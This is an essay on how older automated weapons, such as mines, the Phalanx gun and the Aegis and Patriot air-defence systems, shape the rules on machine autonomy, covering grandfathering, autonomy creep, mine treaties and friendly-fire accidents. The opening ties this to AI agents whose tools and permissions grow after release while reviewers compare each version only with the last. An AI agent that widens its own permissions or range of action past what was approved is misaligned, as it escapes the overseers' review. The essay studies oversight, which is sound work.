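# How older automated systems shape the limits set on AI autonomy

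## How an existing machine becomes the standard for a new rule

Limits on machine autonomy are rules about what a machine may do without a person deciding each step. Governments and regulators have written them for weapons, trading software and, more recently, AI. Most of these rules came after similar machines were already in use, such as mines, ship-defence guns and trading programs, so the drafters had to decide how to treat them. They often left the older system (also called a legacy system) out of the rule or used it as the standard for what is normal. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI models given tools and permissions to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers can gradually expand what an agent does after release, and a reviewer who treats last year's agent as normal may overlook what has changed since.

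A naval mine sits in the water until a passing ship triggers it. An AI-guided attack drone, a type of loitering munition, circles over an area until its sensors detect something that fits its target profile, then dives at it. The target profile is the general pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. No one chooses the particular ship or vehicle in either case. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists both land mines and loitering munitions as weapons with autonomous functions, and adds that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. Yet the main American policy on the subject, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the drone and excludes mines.

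Paul Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* gives the usual reasons for excluding mines, which are that they are simple enough for people to predict what they will do, and that people know where they are because somebody put them there. Scharre also pointed to a weapon that these reasons do not fit. When a ship passes, an encapsulated torpedo mine opens and releases a torpedo that tracks a target nearby, instead of exploding itself. The United States has retired its own, but Russia and China had such mines in service when Scharre wrote. The American exclusion consists of the single word "Mines", so it appears to cover encapsulated torpedo mines too.

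### Autonomy belongs to a function

Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a stated function without human intervention once someone has started it. Anyone using the word has to name the function, because few machines do everything by themselves. A self-driving car steers and brakes alone, but the passenger picks the destination. Naming the function also separates machines that are otherwise alike. Scharre gives the example of a mine and a toaster, which both work by a simple mechanical switch and need no human after activation, though nobody would regulate them in the same way. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) adopted this functional approach in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey of 381 military systems. They reasoned that a weapon that navigates by itself raises few legal or ethical worries, while one that selects its own targets raises many.

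Another approach sorts whole machines into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". Roughly, an automatic device gives a fixed mechanical response (a trip wire, an old thermostat), an automated one follows more elaborate rules, and an autonomous one learns or behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its code. These categories lie on a spectrum of complexity, with no agreed boundaries between them. Boulanin and Verbruggen found the boundaries contested both within and between expert communities. In *Legal Limbo Leaves Killer Robots Off-Leash*, an article on the American security news site The Cipher Brief, Scharre called the attempt to separate the three "generally hopeless". The article nonetheless classed Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, as automatic, along with Israel's Iron Dome and a South Korean border sentry, and described autonomous weapons as not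 yet developed. Under the American directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even where an operator can override it. Phalanx in its self-firing mode meets that test, so the directive's definition makes it a long-established autonomous weapon, while the article does not count it as autonomous at all. In July 2026, Tan still saw no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

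When words give no firm boundary, people tend to judge whether a new machine is normal or new by comparing it with what they already have. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used existing weapons to test definitions. They argued that public concern is about future weapons, so a definition that covers large numbers of present ones has almost certainly missed what is new. This test is useful for catching careless drafting, but it assumes that weapons in wide use are acceptable, which is part of what a rule might be meant to settle. Scharre had also helped shape the Pentagon's policy, so he was partly defending a line he had helped draw. To their credit, the two did not exclude all existing weapons from their own definition, which covers the Israeli Harpy loitering munition, the torpedo mine, and the self-firing defensive systems that at least 30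 countries then had in use or in development.

### Four ways an older system shapes the line

Grandfathering means exempting existing systems, or systems like them, from a new rule or giving them lighter duties. Drafters can do this in at least four ways, and their choice determines how much scrutiny those systems still receive.

A scope exclusion means that a rule does not apply to a type of system at all. The US Department of Defense (2012) excluded mines from the first version of its directive, and the 2023 revision still excludes them. None of the directive's requirements apply to mines, including those on senior review, testing and operator controls, though other law may still apply.

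A review exemption is milder because it keeps the system under the rule and removes only an approval step. The US Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three again before it goes into service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from these approvals if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at equipment, not at people. Phalanx fits this description well. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and the 2023 version of the policy calls for officials to document why it qualifies.

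A definition can have much the same effect as an exemption if it requires more than any system in service can do. The British defence ministry did this when it reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction. A gun that fires at whatever approaches fast enough has no such understanding, so under this definition it is not autonomous, however long it runs unattended. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, traces the British wording to 2011 and finds the American definition more realistic. This is the hardest of the four methods to spot because the rule contains no list of exempt machines.

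The last is the transition clause, common in product law, which protects goods already on the market from new rules. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act so that these duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the date that applies to them come under the Act only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

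This clause covers more systems than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, if one unit is lawfully on the market before the date, other units of the same type and model also benefit. A copy sold in 2029 can therefore count as an old system. Second, the amendment postponed the date by sixteen months. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The delay gave firms more time to prepare, but also more time to put products on the market that the clause would protect. A transition clause need not be open-ended, however. The same amendment gave providers of older systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text a grace period for the Act's transparency duty that ended on 2 December 2026.

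### How autonomy grows in a system already in use

Every one of these arrangements makes most sense if the old system stays roughly what it was. Much software does not. Autonomy creep is growth in what a deployed system does without a human, in steps each too small for anyone to treat the result as a new system. The growth can run along several dimensions:

- functions, when a system that only found targets or drafted messages begins to fire or send them;
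- kinds of target or task, as when a weapon made for radars also attacks vehicles;
- area, physical or digital, in which the system may act;
- duration, the time it runs before a person looks at it again;
- permissions, such as access to an account, a payment card or a weapon release;
- closeness of supervision, from a person who approves each action, to one who watches and can stop the system, to nobody in a position to stop it.

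None of these requires a more advanced machine. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with two anti-radar weapons. The American HARM missile flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and has a range of about 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useful only if the crew fires it at a radar they have already found. The Harpy flies at 185 kilometres an hour with a range of 500 kilometres, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search a wide area and dive on any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre notes that the seekers in two such weapons may work in much the same way, but the person firing a HARM chooses a particular radar, while the person launching a Harpy chooses a region where radars may be. An inspector who looked only for more advanced software could miss that change.

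Not every increase in autonomy warrants review. A missile that learns to steer around obstacles has gained autonomy in one function, but a person may still choose each target. Scharre and Horowitz see little to worry about in that change. They would look more closely at whether a weapon can move, how far it can roam, whether it attacks people or objects, and how much it can destroy. Greater destructive power makes any mistake by an autonomous function more harmful, although it is not itself a form of autonomy.

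Rules deal with a system's growth through a review trigger, which states what kind or size of change sends the system back for approval. Under the American directive, an approved weapon must return for senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this addition to the 2012 text especially important.

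Whether a series of small changes triggers a review can depend on which earlier version the reviewer uses for comparison. Suppose the permitted patrol area of an armed drone grows by a tenth at each of ten updates, making it about 2.6 times its original size (1.1 multiplied by itself ten times). A reviewer who compares each version with the one before sees a ten per cent change each time and may never call for a review, whereas comparison with the last approved version shows the whole increase. The American wording uses the approved version, so in principle it catches the accumulated change, but it does not specify how much difference is "substantial".

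### The case for grandfathering and the case against

Supporters of grandfathering can argue that crews have used supervised defensive weapons for decades and have had time to learn their faults, whereas a new design has no such history. Scharre and Horowitz criticized proposals that would ban whole classes of existing weapons without clear evidence of harm. They said that one set of minimum standards for human control, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would have outlawed weapons as far back as the catapult if strictly applied. The states whose support matters are unlikely to agree to a rule they could not obey.

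People also rely on existing machines, which is a reason to keep allowing them. A ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot, so withdrawing an automatic gun while officials reconsider it is itself dangerous. A company that built a product under the earlier law, and the customers who organised their work around it, have a similar but weaker claim to keep it. Reopening old approvals also costs money and takes up reviewers who might be examining something new.

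Limits on how existing weapons are used are perhaps the better argument for exempting them, because outsiders can check those limits. Scharre and Horowitz found that the defensive systems of 2015 protected crewed vehicles and fixed bases and fired at objects, not people, while operators watched in real time. Perhaps most importantly, in their view, the operators were close enough to switch the weapon off by hand if the software failed. An exemption based on these conditions depends on how people use the weapon and very little on its age.

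Long service is not evidence of safety, however. Anti-personnel mines were used for a very long time before a treaty banned them for its members. Decades in service also need not mean decades of experience with the autonomous function. Air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot have modes in which a human approves each engagement and wartime modes in which the system fires by itself. Human supervision is also a limited safeguard because, as Scharre conceded, operators may not know a system is malfunctioning until it has engaged something it should not have.

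The other objection is that officials can stretch what counts as "like the old one". The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons only if people were located with them. The 2023 revision, which Human Rights Watch (2023) judged an inadequate response to the risks, dropped that condition, so the exemption no longer requires the physical access that Scharre and Horowitz had singled out eight years earlier. It now covers networked defence, where the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. As Scharre observed, the Pentagon can put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle without the special approval that the old text would have required. For uncrewed vehicles, the exemption is also not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

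## Mines: an old autonomous weapon that was later restricted and banned

Mines have been regulated for longer than any other autonomous weapon. They were killing people without a human decision at the moment of firing long before anyone wrote about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, but since 1907 states have written rules on how long they may stay dangerous, where armies may lay them and what records armies must keep. In 1997, more than 120 governments signed a ban on anti-personnel mines.

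### How a mine selects its victim

A mine has an explosive charge and a sensor that sets it off at a threshold someone fixed in advance. In a simple mine, that threshold is the entire target profile.

The classic sea mine works by contact. Soft lead horns stick out of its shell, each holding a glass tube of acid. When a hull bends a horn, the tube breaks and the acid completes a small battery that fires the detonator. Land mines mostly respond to pressure. A typical anti-personnel blast mine goes off under roughly 5 to 15 kilograms, so a small child is heavy enough. An anti-tank mine usually needs well over 100 kilograms, but a bus or a loaded farm cart can trigger it too. A person a few metres away can set off a land mine fitted with a tripwire.

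Later sea mines do not need a collision to explode. A magnetic mine detects the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and an acoustic mine detects the noise of engines and propellers. A pressure mine detects the slight drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Waves can cause similar changes, so designers usually pair the pressure sensor with a magnetic or acoustic one. Some sea mines also have a counter that prevents detonation until a set number of ships have passed, so a mine may explode under a ship following a minesweeper that crossed safely.

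The US Navy moored the Mark 60 CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo mine, in deep water, where it picked out submarines by their sound and ignored surface ships. The torpedo had its own sonar and could run for several kilometres, so the Navy knew where it had left the capsule but not exactly where the explosion would happen. Whether a mine will correctly tell a submarine from a ship by sound is also much harder to predict than whether a lead horn will bend when a ship hits it.

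Whoever lays a mine knows roughly where it is, what sensor it has and what should set it off, but not who or what will come along, when, or whether the war will still be going on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers this uncertainty typical of autonomous weapons in general, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* classes mines as "unsophisticated" examples. Even the location is certain only if someone recorded it and the mine hasn't moved. Floods shift land mines, sea mines break loose from their moorings, and aircraft scatter mines over areas where nobody can plot each one.

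### From the Hague to the UN protocols

The first international limits on mines applied to sea mines. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines in large numbers, and many broke loose and drifted. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians.

Hague Convention VIII limited how long a mine could keep working by itself. An unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke from its mooring. The convention set no fixed limit for anchored mines that stayed in place. States promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, to warn shipping of unwatched minefields once military needs allowed, and to remove their mines after the war.

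The weapons that navies already owned shaped the convention. In the preamble, the states conceded that the "existing position of affairs" made it impossible to forbid contact mines. Article 6 let states keep mines that could not yet meet the technical rules if they promised to convert them as soon as possible, but it set no deadline. The convention also covered only "automatic contact mines", the type then in general use. The magnetic mines that Germany laid off the British coast in 1939 needed no contact, so the wording did not clearly cover them. Many lawyers apply the same principles to newer mines anyway, but they have to justify doing so.

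Land mines got their own rules in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The protocol prohibited armies from directing mines at civilians or using them indiscriminately. In populated areas away from ground fighting, an army had to place hand-laid mines on or near a military objective, or protect civilians with measures such as signs, fences or sentries. Armies also had to record their pre-planned minefields. Mines delivered by aircraft or artillery needed either an accurate record of their location or a mechanism to neutralise them. The protocol did not cover anti-ship mines, which remained under the 1907 convention. It also did not apply to most civil wars, although mines did much of their damage to civilians in civil wars in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique.

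States amended the protocol in 1996 to cover civil wars and to prohibit anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. They also returned to the 1907 idea of limiting how long the weapon works. Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance must destroy themselves and have a backup, called self-deactivation, that makes them inert, for instance when a battery runs down. Hand-laid ones need the same features unless troops fence, mark and watch the minefield.

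Under the technical annex, no more than one activated mine in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after a month and up to ten may still be live after four months. Older stocks again got special treatment, since a state could postpone the detection and self-destruction rules for up to nine years for mines it had already made.

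### A ban defined by the trigger

Canada and like-minded governments thought the 1996 limits were too weak. The CCW works by consensus, so any state with a large stockpile could block stronger ones. These governments therefore negotiated a separate treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which can be extended, to clear mined ground. It allows no reservations and exempts no mines already in service, except a small number kept for training deminers.

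Under the ban, an anti-personnel mine is one that explodes "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", according to the definition quoted in *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington. A member state's soldier may therefore fire an American Claymore, a plastic case that throws steel balls in one direction, by pressing a switch, but may not attach it to a tripwire. The explosive and the likely injuries are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether a person chooses the moment of firing. The rule in effect limits autonomy for a single function (firing) and a single kind of target (people), though the negotiators did not describe it that way.

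Mines designed for vehicles remain legal, although a pressure-fused anti-tank mine, like an anti-personnel mine, detonates without an operator's command. They remain legal even with an anti-handling device, which explodes when somebody tries to lift the mine. States disagree about anti-vehicle mines with fuses, such as tripwires, that are sensitive enough for a person on foot to set off. The ICRC and many member states consider these mines banned whatever their makers call them, while some other states judge them by the purpose they were designed for.

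The Ottawa Convention also bans mines that destroy themselves after a few weeks, which is the main difference between the convention and American policy. Whether a reliable timer is enough depends on the objection to mines. It mostly solves the problem of mines outlasting the war, but it only shortens the time that a weapon that can't distinguish a soldier from a child stays active.

### What the casualty figures measure

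*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, summarises the latest annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists Myanmar as the country with the most casualties, at 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602.

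In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are still laying mines. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half after the Assad government fell, as people returned to areas where the fighting had stopped but the explosives remained. The Syrian case is closer to the harm that the time limits of 1907 and 1996 were meant to prevent.

These totals don't measure how many people the banned weapon hurts, because they also include casualties from anti-vehicle mines, improvised mines, and shells and bombs that failed to explode. They are also not enough to judge how much the treaty has achieved. Campaigners in the 1990s often cited about 26,000 casualties a year. The later figures would be a large improvement on that number, but it was an estimate made before systematic counting. Common Dreams reported that the count began in 1999 and had reached 165,724 by the end of 2024.

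### The withdrawals and American policy

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called these five exits the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ministers from the Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, arguing that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed a free choice of weapons. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The treaty had bound the five but not Russia, their likely enemy, which never joined and has mined Ukraine heavily. Abramson reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

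Five states have left the convention and Lebanon has joined, which took membership from 166 to 162. The five remain parties to the amended CCW protocol, so they have gone back to its 1996 rules on fencing, record-keeping and self-destruction.

Ukraine, by contrast, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which contains no provision for suspension. The other members rejected the move at their annual meeting that December. Withdrawing would not have released Ukraine during the war either. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it takes effect only when the war ends. A government that expects an invasion therefore has a reason to leave beforehand, as Russia's neighbours did.

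The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula, and its policy has changed with its presidents. *Trump Administration Authorizes U.S. Military Use of Non-persistent Landmines* (2020) describes the first Trump administration's decision to allow self-destructing mines anywhere. The previous policy had permitted mines only in Korea. President Biden restored the Korea-only limit in 2022, then made an exception in late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

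Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again in a memorandum signed on 2 December 2025 at the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2025). The memorandum cancelled the Biden rules and replaced them with an interim policy that has no express geographic limit. Regional commanders can authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and inform the Secretary afterwards. The policy still rules out persistent mines in combat. Every mine, including hand-laid ones, must be built to self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. This is stricter than the 1996 protocol, which lets armies use long-lived mines behind a guarded fence.

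Hegseth asked for a recommended permanent policy within 90 days, by early March 2026. No replacement appears to have been published, so the interim text is probably still in force. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch was still asking what American policy was in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). The letter also cited images of American anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The mines came from Gator, an air-dropped system that scatters anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together. Human Rights Watch treated the reports of their use as unconfirmed and asked whether anti-personnel mines had also been used.

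### Long acceptance, or a decision states can reopen

On one reading of this history, states accepted machine-triggered killing long ago and newer autonomous weapons merely continue it. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) describes how this complicates drafting a ban. It divides targeting into three tasks: defining a class of targets, selecting one and engaging it. For a sea mine or an anti-tank mine, people define the class by setting the signature that triggers the mine, and the mine then selects and engages the target. A rule that a human must approve every strike would therefore outlaw mines that many armed forces own. Its drafters would have to accept that result, exempt the mines, or count setting the target criteria as enough human control.

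Sea mines and anti-vehicle mines remain lawful if armed forces follow the rules on their use, and few governments show any wish to give them up. This is only limited evidence that states approve of them. The delegates who regulated contact mines in 1907 did so because they thought a ban was out of reach, and each later agreement on land mines added conditions. The continued use of mines also does not imply that states would accept a weapon with the same kind of trigger that can fly and search for people.

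The ICRC sees the same history as a precedent for prohibition. It notes that militaries usually supervise today's other autonomous weapons and keep them away from civilians. Armies used mines with far fewer limits, civilians suffered as a result, and states first restricted mines and then banned anti-personnel ones. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use, and require human supervision or, where necessary, self-destruction. Mine law has close counterparts to both the ban on weapons that target people and the self-destruct requirement.

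The Ottawa treaty banned even self-destructing mines, which suggests that mines were not banned only because they persisted. This counts against the objection that mines were a special case because they lay in the ground for decades, whereas a drone runs out of fuel in hours. It does not completely refute the objection, because a total ban is easier to check than one that exempts mines with reliable self-destruct timers, and some governments may have preferred it for that reason.

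Several conditions made it possible to reopen the question of mines in the 1990s, and not all of them apply to other weapons. Surgeons and aid workers could recognise mine injuries and trace them to a type of weapon. The military case for mines was open to challenge, and a 1996 ICRC review of 26 conflicts found that anti-personnel mines had seldom had much effect on the outcome. Negotiators could define the weapons to be banned in a few words, by their trigger. They also went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, which made a strong text possible but left some of the largest stockpiles outside it. An autonomous drone strike may leave the same wounds and wreckage as one that a person ordered, so it would be much harder to trace injuries to autonomous weapons.

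The five governments that withdrew from the mine ban treaty based their case on military need and did not try to show that mines had become safe for civilians. Their view of that need changed after 2022, and leaving took six months. Mine law still supports the ICRC's claim that states can prohibit an autonomous weapon they have long used, but it gives less reason to expect the prohibition to hold when a member feels threatened. The ICRC's paper argues that some of the most effective bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon. It is too late to take that safer course with loitering munitions and self-firing guns, which militaries already have in service.

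## Ship-defence guns and air defence: fast reaction as the accepted reason for autonomy

Navies accepted self-firing guns because a crew has very little time to stop an anti-ship missile, a reason that never applied to mines. In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with such missiles. The US Navy later developed Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that entered service in 1980. By 2017, manufacturers had built more than 850 of them for over twenty countries. Armed forces have since given similar autonomy to weapons that protect bases and vehicles. They have also given it to drones that can search for targets for hours, though the argument from speed is much weaker for these drones.

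### One engagement, from search to cease-fire

Phalanx carries its radars and computer on the same mount as the gun, so it can work without the rest of the ship's combat system. The US Navy describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to checking that it is destroyed.

Phalanx's search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures the distance, direction and speed of each contact. To decide whether a contact is a threat, the computer discards anything that is moving away or whose speed falls outside a set minimum and maximum. It also checks whether the contact is heading for the ship or could still turn and hit it. This test does not identify the object. Phalanx does not check for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can qualify as a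 target.

A second radar then tracks the most urgent threat while the computer calculates where to aim. In automatic mode the gun fires once the target is within range, at 3,000 rounds a minute in the early version. The tracking radar follows both the bullets and the missile, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim during the burst. When the radar data indicate a kill, the gun stops firing and the system resumes its search. An operator can stop the firing earlier with a manual override, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, apparently a Navy training text.

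### How much time a person has

Military Machine's *Phalanx CIWS*, an article on a military hobby site, gives the speed of a missile such as the Exocet as 500 to 600 miles an hour. At 250 metres a second (about 560 miles an hour), a missile detected 5 kilometres away, a distance assumed here for easy arithmetic, will hit the ship in 20 seconds. If the gun is effective inside about 1.5 kilometres, the missile comes within range after 14 seconds. That leaves six seconds to destroy it, or rather less, because wreckage from a late hit can still strike the ship.

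The computer uses some of those first 14 seconds to establish a track, which might leave an operator ten seconds to look at the screen and press a button. An operator who approves a shot in that time has hardly had a chance to identify the contact.

In other cases the crew has less time. If the radar picks up the missile at 2 kilometres, the crew has eight seconds before impact, and the missile comes within the gun's range after two. This is close to Military Machine's estimate of six to eight seconds for a whole engagement. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers the full 5 kilometres in just over seven seconds. Several missiles may arrive together, and no one could approve each correction of the aim within a burst. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, found reported response times of around six seconds for several other short-range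 weapons, measured from detection to engagement in automatic mode.

The need for fast reaction is therefore a strong reason for autonomy against missiles that are fast or detected late, and a weaker one against a single slow missile. It justifies having an automatic mode, but a captain still has to decide when the danger is great enough to switch it on.

### Who fires in each mode

Phalanx has a manual mode, in which an operator authorises the firing, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only intervene to stop it. The current version can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, and it gives operators a better way to check targets. *Last line of defense*, published by its maker, RTX, describes control stations that let operators identify a target by eye before engaging it.

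Aegis is a much larger system that links a warship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. It can run manually, with the crew making each decision, or semi-automatically. In automatic mode, it fires at contacts that match rules the crew set in advance, unless someone intervenes. The Navy calls these rules doctrine, and they can be narrow, for instance covering only fast, low-flying contacts from one direction.

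Patriot is an army system that launches missiles from trucks against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew in a control station sees symbols that the software has already classified. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. Accounts of automatic mode conflict. Bode and Watts quote one in which a human must still make the final launch decision, but also state that Patriot can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". On the second account, the crew has a few seconds to veto a launch.

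Bode and Watts report that since 1987 American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such missile defences fire, but has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thought the law had made little practical difference and that a "warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy it.

### Four accidents and who gave the order

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had moved F-14 fighters there, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The previous year, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had then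 given its captains more freedom to fire first.

Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending. The system had also changed the airliner's track number without Rogers knowing, and the old number now belonged to an American A-6 attack aircraft. Rogers ordered the launch about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis received the same radar data over a link but held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

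The official inquiry, as quoted by Bode and Watts, found that Aegis had "performed as designed", because identifying the type of aircraft was a job for people. The inquiry attributed much of the crew's error to stress. It also faulted an officer for not adequately checking the information given to Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Secretary of Defense cancelled an administrative censure when approving the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

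The second accident involved Phalanx itself. During an exercise on 4 June 1996, a US Navy A-6 was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri*. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that the ship's gunners had the aircraft in their sights instead of the target, and the gun shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that a Japanese inquiry blamed the captain and the gunnery officer, who had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position. An aircraft and the target it tows follow nearly the same path, so a test of speed and heading could not reliably tell them apart, and the aviators' safety depended on when the officer gave the order.

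Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's finding that the software's criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, when they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The inquiry also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably without warning in the cockpit, so the plane sent no friendly reply.

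The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery lacked full communications with headquarters because much of its radio equipment was still on its way from the United States. The American inquiry put more weight on the fault in the aircraft. It found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

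Eleven days later, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch. Such agreement is weak evidence when the batteries use similar radars and software, because one flaw can cause the same error in both.

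A person gave the order to fire in all four accidents, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a weapon fires by itself. They do show how little protection a human decision can give, since the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification and the *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct information on a display. A better example is from February 1991, when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody died.

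The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified another cause of the Patriot accidents. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq its crews faced nine threatening ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

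A similar mistake occurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but killed no one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the second jet's crew had felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed.

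### Whether practice lowered the standard of human control

Bode and Watts see a pattern in these accidents that the inquiries tended to miss because they focused on individual error. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: eleven short-range weapons, eleven that defend a wider area and six that defend against ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's automated functions and upgrades and, where they could, its response time and how many targets it could handle at once. Their sources were public, including manufacturers' brochures, government documents and press reports.

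They then examined the Aegis and Patriot failures described above, along with two others. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176.

They concluded that human control over particular targets had become "meaningless" in some situations. Operators who once aimed and fired now mostly watch a machine, and they are expected to step in during the few seconds when it fails. To do that well, they would need to know how the system classifies targets and where it tends to go wrong, and they would need independent information about the surrounding airspace and enough time to question the machine's answer. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, which is long by air-defence standards, but they lacked most of the knowledge and independent information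 they needed.

Bode and Watts also argue that decades of such practice created a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. Designers added automation one upgrade at a time, armies trained crews to work with it, and a few seconds of supervision came to seem normal before the UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. No government had announced that this was adequate human control. If diplomats define human control by looking at weapons they regard as unproblematic, they may write this weak version into law.

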